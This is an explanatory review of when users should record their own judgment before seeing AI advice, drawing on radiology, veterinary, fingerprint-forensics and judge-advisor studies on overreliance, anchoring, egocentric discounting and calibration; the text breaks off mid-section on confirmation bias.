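# Asking People for Their Own Judgment Before Showing Them AI Advice or Evidence

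## What deciding before seeing the AI's answer involves

People who build AI tools for questions such as what a scan shows or whether a borrower will repay a loan have to choose when the AI's answer appears. In a decide-first workflow, the user records an answer, then sees the AI's output and may revise. In an AI-first workflow, the output appears before or while the user forms an answer. The user ends up with the same information either way, so a perfectly rational user would reach the same conclusion under both. Real users' conclusions often differ between the two, and psychologists studied this difference with human advisors long before anyone studied it with AI.

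### One X-ray, three workflows

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to read X-rays with help from an AI tool, and varied only when the radiologists saw the tool's predictions. Each X-ray came with a list of 33 possible findings. For each finding, the radiologists set a slider to how likely it was, marked it present or absent, and said whether a colleague should take a second look. The AI tool, which averages the predictions of eight neural networks, also estimated the likelihood of each finding.

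Suppose a dog has a little fluid around one lung. The radiologist would notice it on a careful look, but the tool puts the likelihood of fluid at 20% and so misses it.

If the tool's ratings appear with the image, the radiologist sees them before studying it. In the interface that Fogliato and colleagues built, a red triangle stood beside every finding that the tool rated at 60% or higher. For example, a triangle beside "enlarged heart" leads the radiologist to check the heart, which is enlarged, and then to look more quickly for the other findings. Fluid has no triangle, and because every finding starts out marked absent, it can stay marked absent without the radiologist having decided whether it is there.

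The tool can also show its figures only when the user clicks a button. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this "on demand" design on a different task, in which participants picked low-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in photographed meals. A radiologist with such a button might read the whole image, find the fluid, feel unsure about the heart, and ask for help. Or the radiologist might press the button out of habit as soon as the image loads, and so see the AI's answer before making a judgment. This second outcome is quite likely. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* describes two experiments by Gino and Moore in which people estimated strangers' weights from photographs. Advice appeared automatically in one experiment and required a click in the other. People clicked on almost every trial, and they used the advice to the same extent in both.

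In the decide-first version, the radiologist marks all 33 findings with the tool's figures hidden, then clicks a button to show the figures and triangles. The radiologist may then change any answer. A radiologist who has marked fluid as present and then sees the tool's 20% has to notice that the two conflict and choose between them, which the AI-first reader never had to do.

*Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist who would have found the fluid in this dog without help reports clear lungs because the tool missed it. *Underreliance* is rejecting the AI when it is right and the user is wrong, as when the tool marks a small fracture that the radiologist overlooked, but the radiologist keeps their original answer of "absent".

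*Anchoring* is the pull of an earlier value or answer on a later judgment. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) gives the textbook example: people who are first asked whether Elvis died older or younger than 45 guess a lower age of death than people first asked about 75. On the X-ray, the anchor could be the tool's 20%, if the radiologist sees it first, or the radiologist's own "present", once that is on record. Unlike the number in the quiz question, which is no evidence about Elvis, a decent tool's 20% is evidence about the dog, so moving towards it may be sensible. The word "bias" fits when users move further than the evidence warrants, or less far.

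The *switch rate* is the share of disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. It is popular because it is easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether switching improved the user's accuracy. For example, two radiologists might each disagree with the tool on ten findings, with the tool right on six and the radiologist right on four. If each switches on four findings, both have a switch rate of 40%. But if one switches only where the tool was right and the other only where it was wrong, the first ends with eight correct answers and the second with none.

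Switch rates can also be measured only when people give a first answer. When a reader sees the AI's answer first, there is no record of what they would have said alone. If the reader and the tool both miss the fluid, nobody can tell whether the tool caused the reader's miss. Researchers therefore use groups that work without AI, or that answer first, to estimate what the AI-first group would have done. This comparison can show the tool's average effect, but not whether it caused a particular miss.

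### Where the procedure comes from

Psychologists who study advice had asked people for a first answer for years, mainly for this measurement. They usually use the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One person, the judge, is responsible for the decision, and one or more advisors make recommendations but have no vote. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that existing research had missed this ordinary situation, because studies of groups treated all members as equals and studies of individuals left other people out. Sniezek and Buckley's judges chose between two answers to factual questions, such as whether Americans spent 41% of their food money in supermarkets or in restaurants. Even in this first study, some judges answered before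 they heard from the advisors, and others heard the advisors first.

In the experiments that followed, judges usually gave a first opinion, received advice, and then made a final judgment. This sequence is convenient because, as Treffenstädt explains, a researcher can use the numbers given before and after the advice to compute how far the judge moved towards the advisor (the *weight of advice*). He also points out that many of these studies had no advisor present. Judges received computer-generated numbers or earlier participants' answers, so it was easy to adapt the design to AI advice.

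However, asking for a first answer changes the judgment it is meant to measure. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies on this and found that people who saw advice first adjusted away from it, so fewer of their estimates landed close to the advice than among people who had answered first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes the task, in which participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a small bonus for coming within three years. In one study, with 605 people, the advice was the median guess of an earlier group, which is about the best advice available for this task. People who saw it before the photograph trusted it less and guessed a little above or below it. In another study, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was absurd, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40, and the people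 who saw advice first stayed too close to it. Answering first gave more accurate results overall, and both orders gave better results than having no advice.

That is the most direct support in the older literature for deciding first, but the study's conditions favored that approach. Everyone can guess ages from faces, so all participants had a first answer worth protecting. They also believed that the advice came from one other survey taker, and they had no reason to think that person was a better judge than they were. A radiologist whose AI tool has the better record does have such a reason.

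In medicine, the idea grew out of work on diagnostic error. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments are errors of thinking, and that doctors can learn to catch them through metacognition, or monitoring their own reasoning. A teaching note on the article in the University of Maryland's UMEM Educational Pearls mentions a doctor who mistakes a head injury for drunkenness, and lists anchoring among the biases that such monitoring can avoid. The remedy was for doctors to learn which situations tend to mislead and, when they meet one, to make themselves stop and consider what else could be wrong with the patient.

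Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed these habits in a wider group of "forcing functions" that vary in strength. A strong one is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody can give one by mistake. If-then rules are weaker, and gentle nudges are weaker still. They defined cognitive forcing functions as rules that depend on the clinician consciously stepping back and considering alternatives. They called cognitive debiasing "an inexact science" and noted that many clinical maxims of this kind had a long tradition but hardly any formal testing.

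In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI interfaces. They defined a cognitive forcing function as anything that interrupts quick, heuristic reasoning at the moment of decision. They gave three examples: asking for the user's own decision before showing the AI's suggestion, showing the suggestion only when the user clicks a button, and making the user wait 30 seconds for it. In their experiment, people overrelied on the AI less with these steps than with ordinary explanations.

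Croskerry's approach requires doctors to think of alternatives, but a decide-first screen only requires users to enter an answer before seeing the AI's. A radiologist can leave all 33 findings at "absent" and click through to the tool's figures, completing the step without thinking.

### What it is meant to protect, and what it may cost

The case for deciding first rests on the idea that the user knows something the AI does not. The radiologist, for example, can see the fluid. When the AI answers first, the user may never apply that knowledge, because nothing prompts the careful look it depends on. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people seldom weigh each AI suggestion on its merits, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is and act on that. Answering first gets users to look carefully before they have a suggestion to rely on. Buçinca and colleagues also hoped that users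 who had committed to an answer would be curious why the AI disagreed and would read its explanation properly.

Users who decide before seeing the AI's answer may not change their minds afterward. Fogliato and colleagues were surprised at how rarely radiologists who had decided first revised a finding when the tool's output contradicted it. They connect this with earlier research on why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including a study by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people regretted reversals more even though the reversals had improved the outcome. Revising also takes effort, because the radiologist has to reopen an analysis that felt finished.

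Advice experiments also find *egocentric discounting*, in which people give their own estimate more weight than equally good advice. According to Treffenstädt, it is among the most robust results in the judge-advisor literature. It occurs in both novices and experts. It also occurs when the advice is a statistical forecast better than the person's own, even if they get feedback on the outcomes, a situation close to that of a professional with a good AI tool. Because participants in these studies usually answer before they see the advice, most of this evidence describes people in a decide-first workflow.

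Other research casts doubt on committing early. Once people start to favour one option, they tend to read new information as supporting it. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013) found this effect at similar strength across choices about gambles, song downloads and other matters. Carlson and Russo, who studied mock jurors, concluded that "any form of overall judgment should be delayed as long as possible", as quoted in an American Psychological Association press release. A decide-first workflow does nearly the opposite. The conflict is smaller for the radiologist, who has the entire image from the start, so the AI's output is the only late evidence to distort. But the workflow is supposed to help the user judge that output.

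Even the on-request button has some of this problem. Buçinca and colleagues included it because they argued that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already thinks. The experiments behind that claim, reported in *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004), studied consumers who had formed preliminary opinions before they received an expert's recommendation. A decide-first workflow deliberately has every user form an opinion before seeing the advice.

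So there is a gain and a loss, and a little algebra shows how they trade off. Consider only findings on which the radiologist's unaided answer would differ from the tool's. Each finding is either present or absent, so one of the two is right. Let $q$ be the share of these disagreements in which the tool is right. Suppose that deciding first, compared with seeing the tool's figures at once, lowers the rate at which the radiologist ends up with the tool's answer by $a$ when the tool is wrong and by $b$ when it is right. If the order makes no difference where the two agree, accuracy on the disputed findings changes by

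$$(1-q)\,a - q\,b .$$

Deciding first therefore improves accuracy on the disputed findings only if $a/b$ is larger than $q/(1-q)$. With a tool that is right in 70% of disagreements, the workflow has to cut wrong switches by more than 2.3 times as many percentage points as right ones. If it cuts both by ten points, accuracy falls by four points. If it cuts wrong switches by twenty points and right ones by five, accuracy rises by two and a half.

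The question for every experiment on these workflows is when answering before seeing the AI's answer improves decisions and when it worsens them. That depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the user, which varies from one user to the next, and on whether answering first makes users more discerning or only more stubborn. The first hint, from the radiologists at Mars, is not encouraging, because those who answered first agreed with the tool less often whether or not it was right.

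## What the user is asked to record first

Whether answering first makes users more discerning depends partly on what they have to enter, which can range from a single click to a paragraph of reasoning. More detailed responses require more work before the AI's answer appears, but they also give the system more information about the user's thinking.

### One dog, five first answers

The vet treating the dog from the earlier X-ray example has to decide whether heart failure, infection, a tumour or bleeding is causing the fluid around its lung. The vet leans towards heart failure because the dog's heart is enlarged. The AI tool's answer, still hidden, is infection.

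The vet could simply click "heart failure". This takes almost no effort beyond making up their mind, and it shows whether the vet and the tool disagree and whether the vet later switches. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an AI assistant that argued the budget was too high, and decided again. The study counted a change from approval to rejection as following the assistant. But a single choice doesn't show how firmly the user held it, so a vet who is certain and a vet who is torn between two diagnoses leave the same record.

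The vet could add a confidence rating, such as "heart failure, 60% sure". Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, say this takes little extra effort. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used a single slider from −100 to 100 to record both the choice and the confidence. The side gives the choice, and the distance from zero gives the confidence. The system can then compare the vet's 60% with the tool's own estimate, and could call in a colleague when both are sure but disagree.

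The confidence scale matters, though. Ma and colleagues told participants choosing between two answers that they might want to switch to the other answer if their confidence was below 50%. That advice doesn't work with four possible diagnoses, because a vet can sensibly favour heart failure at 40% if no other diagnosis is more likely. A rating from 1 to 5 is easier to give, but nobody can check whether a 4 is too high, only whether answers rated 4 are right more often than those rated 3.

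Probabilities over all the options take more work. The vet enters heart failure 45%, infection 35%, tumour 15%, bleeding 5%, and so has to think about diagnoses they might otherwise have dismissed. Now the system can see that infection was a close second. It can also combine the two opinions. Suppose that the tool answers "infection" three times as often for dogs with an infection as for dogs with heart failure. Bayes' rule multiplies the vet's odds by that ratio:

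$$\frac{35}{45}\times 3 = \frac{7}{3}$$

Infection is now more than twice as likely as heart failure, assuming the vet and the tool make independent mistakes. They probably don't, because both use the same X-ray, so the real shift should be smaller.

A vet can rank possible diagnoses ("heart failure, infection, tumour") without giving numbers, but has to come up with them if the form has a blank box instead of a menu. If the tool's answer is infection and the vet ranked it second, the two disagree about the order. If the vet didn't list it, the tool has raised something the vet overlooked, and the interface could point that out. A ranked list does not show how close the diagnoses are, since 90% against 5% gives the same order as 45% against 35%. The list can also be used by tools that set out evidence for each diagnosis.

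Finally, the vet could write out reasons, such as "Heart failure, because the heart is enlarged and she coughs at night." This is the slowest form, but it lets a colleague or an AI see what the vet left out. If the dog also has a fever and the vet hasn't mentioned it, the tool could bring up the fever instead of just displaying "infection". There is some evidence that this kind of response works. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that when trivia teams guessed before seeing AI answers, explanations citing specific clues in the question helped them abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

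### Asking for confidence, and correcting it

Ma and colleagues ran the most detailed set of experiments on confidence ratings before AI advice. They measured how well people's ratings matched their accuracy with the *expected calibration error*. This sorts a person's answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

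$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers. Someone who gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each set, has an error of (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15.

In Ma and colleagues' first study, 94 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%, saw the prediction of a model that was right on 15 of the 20 profiles, and answered again. People with larger calibration errors made more mistakes both when the model was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Part of this apparent link between confidence and reliance may just be skill, because the study counted every wrong final answer as misplaced reliance, even when the person had been wrong from the start. Someone who is bad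 at the task and doesn't know it would do poorly on all these measures.

Their second study left out the AI and compared three ways of improving calibration among 241 people:

- One group had to say, before rating their confidence, which features of the profile favoured the other answer and why they might be wrong.
- Another group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction.
- A third group practised on 20 extra profiles, saw the true answer each time, and got a summary of how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

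All three groups were more accurate than a control group, but only the counter-arguments and the feedback improved calibration. People who had to argue against themselves also found the task more complex and mentally demanding, and any interface that asks for written reasons may have the same problem. The control group was the worst calibrated but rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the counter-argument and feedback groups rated theirs, so asking users whether their confidence is about right is not much use.

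The third study reintroduced the AI and displayed its confidence. Half of the 117 participants had the feedback session first. They more often went with the more confident judgment, whether their own or the model's, and they rejected correct advice less often. But they followed wrong advice about as often as the others, and they made more errors on cases where the model was confidently wrong or right with low confidence. Their final accuracy was higher than the other group's, but so was their accuracy before they saw any advice, which at 78% was already above the model's 75%. The advice did not improve their accuracy significantly. The feedback session had taught them the task as well as their limits, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better-calibrated confidence.

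Confidence also predicted switching in later studies. Takayanagi and colleagues had 121 people predict whether share prices would rise or fall after reading summaries of company earnings calls. When the AI's prediction differed from theirs, people with below-median confidence switched to it 42.3% of the time, while those with above-median confidence did so 23.2% of the time. The AI's stated accuracy made more difference to the confident participants, who accepted 16.0% of its conflicting predictions when told it was 51% accurate and 29.8% when told it was 80% accurate. The less confident participants accepted 39.8% and 44.9%, respectively.

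Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that shaping people's confidence could improve how well they perform with AI by nearly 50%. They got this figure by comparing how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were confident in their own and when they were not. They did not train or adjust anyone's confidence, so the figure is an estimate of what perfect control over confidence might achieve.

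Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same pattern among 27 people solving visual puzzles. Each extra point of confidence on a 1-to-5 scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Someone who would switch half the time at one confidence level would switch about 37% of the time one level higher.

Their study also shows why the rating has to come early. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left confidence roughly unchanged. Adding an explanation raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who rated their own ability higher before a task gave more complete answers, while ratings made afterwards showed no such link.

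Even an early confidence rating depends on more than the case at hand. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes earlier research in which people lost confidence in themselves when the AI got worse, because its worse advice led to more joint errors and therefore more negative feedback. After fifty cases with a bad tool, a vet's "60%" may reflect the tool's record as well as the dog's symptoms.

### What fingerprint examiners write down first

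Forensic scientists have developed much stricter rules for first records than AI designers have. A fingerprint examiner compares a trace, such as a smudged print from a crime scene, with a reference sample, such as a suspect's print. An examiner who has seen the suspect's print may start to find its features in the smudge. This kind of circular reasoning contributed to the FBI's error in linking Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* connects that case with the FBI's greater emphasis on working from evidence to suspect.

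An earlier procedure, sequential unmasking, had examiners document the trace before they saw the reference sample. They could then change their analysis freely, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that a documented change can be just as biased as an undocumented one, though easier to spot. Their *linear sequential unmasking* therefore also limits the changes. They suggested, for example, that a laboratory could cap the number of changes at some proportion of the analysis, or let examiners add features but not delete any.

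Their most interesting proposal ties the limit on revisions to the examiner's confidence. Examiners mark each judgment on the trace as, for example, green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. They can revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, since the change is easy to explain. Revising a judgment marked certain could trigger a blind review by a second examiner, or the laboratory could forbid it. Many low-confidence marks on a trace also serve as an early warning, and several examiners could then analyse it independently and agree on what it shows before anyone sees the suspect's print.

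Some laboratories have examiners record their own observations first. In a police fingerprint system described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, examiners colour-code the features of the trace, then use a separate colour, blue, for anything they add after seeing the reference print.

Unlike the vet's, the examiner's first record describes the evidence and leaves the verdict open. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, examiners marked a print's features and decided whether it was good enough to use before they saw the comparison print, without yet saying whose print it was. The vet could likewise record "fluid around one lung, enlarged heart, fever" and hold back the diagnosis until the tool's answer appears. This would partly follow Carlson and Russo's advice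 to delay overall judgments, because the vet would commit only to observations.

Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to expert decisions in general. Experts should see only information relevant to their task, and *Evaluating the validity of testimony* says they should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist, for example, examines the body before anything else. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from the American forensic statistics centre CSAFE, summarises a worksheet for applying this in laboratories. By these criteria an AI's diagnosis would come late, since it is relevant but highly suggestive.

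There is better evidence that AI advice and irrelevant information bias people's judgments than that recording a judgment first prevents this. In the simulated police searches in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants judged faces to be more alike when they believed that the software had found greater similarity, although the researchers had assigned the similarity scores at random. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) report that their own earlier test of sequencing found no benefit. They had 308 lay people assess an offender's risk of reoffending with a standard scoring tool. One group saw only relevant facts, another saw irrelevant facts before using the tool, and a third saw them afterwards. The irrelevant facts biased the final assessments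 by the same amount whether people saw them before or after using the tool.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who defend the expanded method, objected that the method would exclude irrelevant facts altogether, and that real examiners, unlike these participants, don't get the correct score after using the tool. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that forensic psychologists often have little guidance on which facts are relevant, and that showing the correct score gave all participants the same starting point.

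The second objection seems to me to be the stronger one.

If learning irrelevant facts late helped people score the case more accurately, showing everyone the correct score would have removed that advantage. The experiment also left out the limits on changes that Dror and colleagues consider essential. It does show that recording one step early, with no limits on what follows, doesn't protect the final judgment from whatever the person learns next. Shielding examiners from biasing information while giving them everything they need is also hard in practice, as the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs notes.

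### Settings that change what a first answer does

An interface can lock a first answer in two ways. It can keep the original on file while the user gives a separate final answer, as most experiments do. Or it can stop the user from changing their mind, as the strictest of Dror and colleagues' proposals would. Forbidding changes makes more sense for fingerprints than for AI advice. A suspect's print is a poor guide to what details a smudged print contains, whereas the tool's diagnosis is a second opinion on the question the vet is answering. If the tool is right in 70% of disagreements, forbidding changes to confident answers would preserve many errors. Logging the changes has a much smaller downside and would suit both settings.

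Who sees the first answer probably matters too. In the police fingerprint system, two examiners analyse each print without knowing the other's opinion. In Gor and colleagues' trivia experiment, teams conferred and gave the moderator an agreed guess, which earned no points, before they saw answers from two AI teammates. When one AI backed a team's wrong guess, the team failed to adopt a correct AI answer 64.5% of the time. Since every team guessed aloud, the experiment can't show whether private guesses would have been easier to abandon. But people have to explain a visible change of mind, which is easier if they marked their first answer "not very sure".

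The user may also record a judgment after seeing only part of the case. In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, examiners judged a small piece of a print, then judged again as each new region appeared, through 13 stages. Researchers can use this to see how much evidence an examiner needs before declaring a match. In a clinic, a vet might diagnose from the X-ray before the blood results arrive, which saves waiting but commits them to a diagnosis early. And if the AI has the blood results and the vet doesn't, a disagreement between them is little evidence of whose judgment is better.

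The first answer can be optional. This spares users effort they don't want, but those who skip it may be the ones who most need to think. Gino and Moore's experiments, in which people clicked for advice on almost every trial, suggest that many users would go straight to the AI.

### Placeholder answers

Making the first answer compulsory creates a different problem. A vet with a full waiting room can click "heart failure" because it is at the top of the menu, then read and accept the tool's answer, and the record will still show that they made their own judgment first.

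A few placeholder answers can distort the record. Suppose a vet who thinks each case through disagrees with the tool on 20 of every 100 cases and switches to its diagnosis on six, a switch rate of 30%. Now suppose that on ten of the 100 cases the vet instead picks one of the four diagnoses at random and then accepts whatever the tool gives. On average, the other 90 cases produce 18 disagreements and 5.4 switches, and the ten placeholders add 7.5 disagreements, all switches. The switch rate rises to 51%, which makes the vet look far more persuadable than they are.

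Researchers mostly look for carelessness across a whole session. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked for a prediction and a confidence rating before showing AI advice. They excluded people who both failed three attention checks and were among the fastest 5%, as well as people who answered mechanically, such as by repeatedly picking the same option. This reduced the sample from 365 to 348 (4.7%). Takayanagi and colleagues excluded four of 125 people (3.2%) for failing attention checks.

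These percentages don't measure how common placeholders are. Tsuchiya and Baba's speed rule could catch at most 5% of people, and neither method would detect someone who is careful on most cases and rushes a few. The participants were also paid and knew they were in an experiment. Rates among busy professionals could be much higher.

A better way to test whether first answers are genuine is to compare them with the answers of people who have no AI. Tsuchiya and Baba chose tasks on which people working alone get 60–70% right, and their participants' first answers were 64% correct on average, so most of those answers were probably genuine. The test is weaker when the same answer is usually right. Most of the 33 findings on a typical X-ray are absent, so a radiologist who leaves every slider where it started will look fairly accurate.

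A hospital can check its own logs for very fast first answers and for answers that match the default suspiciously often. It can also remove the default, so that "absent" is recorded only when somebody chooses it. Ma and colleagues suggest inferring confidence from behaviour such as hesitation, so that users don't have to rate it. Takayanagi and colleagues tried to predict confidence from traits of the user and the task, but their two-way predictions were right only 67% of the time, which is too unreliable to replace asking.

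A "not sure yet" button would give the hurried vet an honest alternative to a random click and keep false disagreements out of the record. But it would let them skip the thinking that the first answer is meant to prompt.

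## How the AI's answer and the user's own first answer bias the final one

Even an honest first answer can lead to a bad final one, because the user still has to combine it with the AI's, and people do this badly in two ways. Seeing advice early affects which evidence people look for and how far they move from the advice. Answering first makes them discount advice and give too much weight to evidence that agrees with their answer. Changing whether the advice or the user's answer comes first mostly replaces one bias with the other.

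### What the order does to an ideal reasoner

For an ideal reasoner, the order of the same information makes no difference. Take the dog with fluid around one lung. Suppose that one dog in five at this clinic has such fluid, so the odds are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at the X-ray. What the radiologist sees on the image is 12 times as common in dogs with fluid as in dogs without it. The tool reports "no fluid" for 40% of the dogs that have it and 80% of the dogs that don't, so this report is half as common among dogs with fluid. If the tool and the radiologist err independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by both factors:

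$$\frac{1}{4}\times 12\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{3}{2}$$

The odds of fluid are now 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. A radiologist who reads the image first goes from 20% to 75%, then down to 60%. One who sees the tool's report first goes from 20% to 11%, then up to 60%. Without independence the factors would change, but the order still wouldn't matter.

A radiologist who writes down a 75% chance of fluid before giving a final answer gains no new evidence, because the estimate is based only on the image. If the radiologist later treats that estimate as another reason to believe the fluid is there, they are counting the image twice.

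Real users depart from this benchmark when they weigh the same information differently depending on when they see it. They also depart from it when they gather different information, as when a radiologist who has read the AI's answer of "no fluid" doesn't look carefully at the lung. This isn't always a mistake. Unlike an ideal reasoner, a radiologist with forty X-rays to read has limited attention, and might sensibly spend less time on those where a good tool reports high confidence. But doing so can lead them to miss the tool's errors when it is confident and wrong.

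### When the advice comes first

In Rader and colleagues' experiments on guessing ages from photographs, people who saw the advice first were more likely to search for additional cues than people who had already answered. They were also less confident in the advice, which explained, at least statistically, why their guesses ended up further from it.

Yet people who saw absurd advice first stayed too close to it. Both results make sense if people start from the advice and adjust by a moderate amount whether or not it is good. Suppose the man in the photograph is 40. Someone who starts from good advice of 40 and feels obliged to adjust might say 43, which is slightly worse than repeating the advice. Someone who starts from 60 might come down to 52, which is still far off. Rader and colleagues found that people also moved away from the anchor in classic anchoring questions when it was the median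 of people's independent guesses, so the effect isn't only a reaction to advice from strangers.

An AI's answer could lead users to rely on it too little when the AI is good and too much when it is bad. Whether the answer also prompts them to search probably depends on how much they trust the AI.

### How far people move from their own answer

Researchers compute the weight of advice from three numbers:

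$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{first}}{\text{advice}-\text{first}}$$

Suppose a builder estimates that a job will take 40 days, an AI tool estimates 80, and the builder settles on 50. The builder has moved 10 of the 40 days between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Staying at 40 would give 0, adopting the tool's 80 would give 1, moving past it to 90 would give 1.25, and dropping to 30 would give −0.25. If the builder had also started at 80, the formula would divide by zero, even though the tool's agreement might have made the builder more confident.

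The right weight depends on who makes smaller errors. If neither the user nor the advisor is biased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

$$w^{*}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{user}}^{2}}{\sigma_{\text{user}}^{2}+\sigma_{\text{advisor}}^{2}}$$

where σ is the typical size of each one's errors. Equally good estimators should meet in the middle, at 0.5. A tool whose typical error is half the builder's deserves 4/(4+1) = 0.8, which would take the builder to 72 days. This is easy to forget when reading the literature. As *Context of advice* points out, many experiments give people expert advice, and there even an equal split amounts to egocentric discounting.

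In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies, and asked what they would pay for it in a fourth. People discounted advice relative to their own opinion. They also formed a view of each advisor quickly and revised it unevenly, so an advisor could probably lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If the same is true of software, people could keep discounting a tool that made an early mistake long after it has earned more trust.

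*Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) lists 40 advice experiments from 17 publications. In every experiment, the weight of advice fell below 0.5 in at least one condition, usually the baseline. A weight below 0.5 means people moved less than halfway from their own first answer to the advice. Paying people for accuracy tends to reduce this discounting of advice but not eliminate it.

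The average weight can be misleading, though, because people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases, according to *Seeking advice*. A builder who ignores the tool three times and copies it the fourth time has an average weight of 0.25, the same as a builder who moves a quarter of the way toward the tool's answer every time. Choices such as "present" or "absent" don't allow partial movement, so researchers use the switch rate instead.

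In Rader and colleagues' experiments, as the Association for Psychological Science describes them, people who answered first trusted advice that was close to their own guess and tended to ignore advice that was very different. This is partly sensible, since a wildly different number is more likely to be wrong. But it means that people get the least help when their own guess is far off.

Conversations with an AI may work differently. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. People who started farther from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, while judging its advice less correct. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, because a person who already agrees with the AI cannot move closer to it. The weight of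 advice exists partly to correct for this. The task also had no objectively right ranking. Still, people moved towards advice they rated as less correct, so asking users what they think of an AI is a bad way to find out how much it influences them.

### Why people favour their own answer

Researchers disagree about what causes egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, think it happens because people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's, and trust each estimate according to the support they can find for it. This would explain why people respond to the quality of the advice and to their own level of expertise. It also suggests that the AI in a decide-first interface could reduce the discount by giving its reasons.

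Morin and colleagues doubt that people favour their first estimate only because they know the reasons behind it. In experiments they review, people still favoured that estimate when they could no longer see the cues they had based it on. They also gave too much weight to somebody else's estimate when the experimenter falsely told them it was their own, even though they couldn't have had private reasons for it.

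This false-label experiment also counts against ordinary anchoring. If a first answer worked like the age in the Elvis question, it shouldn't matter whose answer people think it is. The discount also persisted when people made unrelated estimates between their first and final answers, which should have weakened an anchor. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel add that people in their studies underused advice even when nobody had asked them for a first estimate, so they had no explicit anchor. But Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also say that these people formed estimates in their heads, and those can act as anchors too.

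People may also stick to their first answer because they want to be consistent. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think this is unlikely in their own experiments, where people answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy. But they accept that the motive could be strong when an opinion is public or a change of mind feels threatening. If a radiologist's first reading goes into a file that colleagues can open, the opinion is public, so the wish to be consistent may matter more in hospitals than it did in the laboratory.

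People may discount advice because they believe they are better than the average advisor. If they are right, discounting is rational, and an advisor's disagreement is a reason to doubt the advisor. Morin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why people would think they are better on topics where they have no special knowledge.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a later chapter of the thesis that contains *Context of advice*, offers a more charitable explanation. People in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but being too trusting can end very badly outside the laboratory, so on this view they bring a sensible caution into a setting that doesn't require it. Morin and colleagues are not convinced, partly because participants usually see another person's answer without any sign that this person is trying to persuade them. An AI recommendation is openly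 an attempt to influence the user, though, so wariness might matter more there.

Morin and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the results. The false-label finding is the most awkward for designers of decide-first screens, because these screens usually show the user's answer and the AI's side by side, labeled by source.

### Evidence that arrives after a choice

A first answer also changes how people use evidence that comes later, even when it isn't advice. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, had ten people watch a cloud of moving dots and say whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. The participants then watched a second cloud, whose direction was independent of the first, and estimated the average direction of the two. The researchers modelled this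 estimate as a weighted sum:

$$\text{estimate}=w_1X_1+w_2X_2+\text{noise}$$

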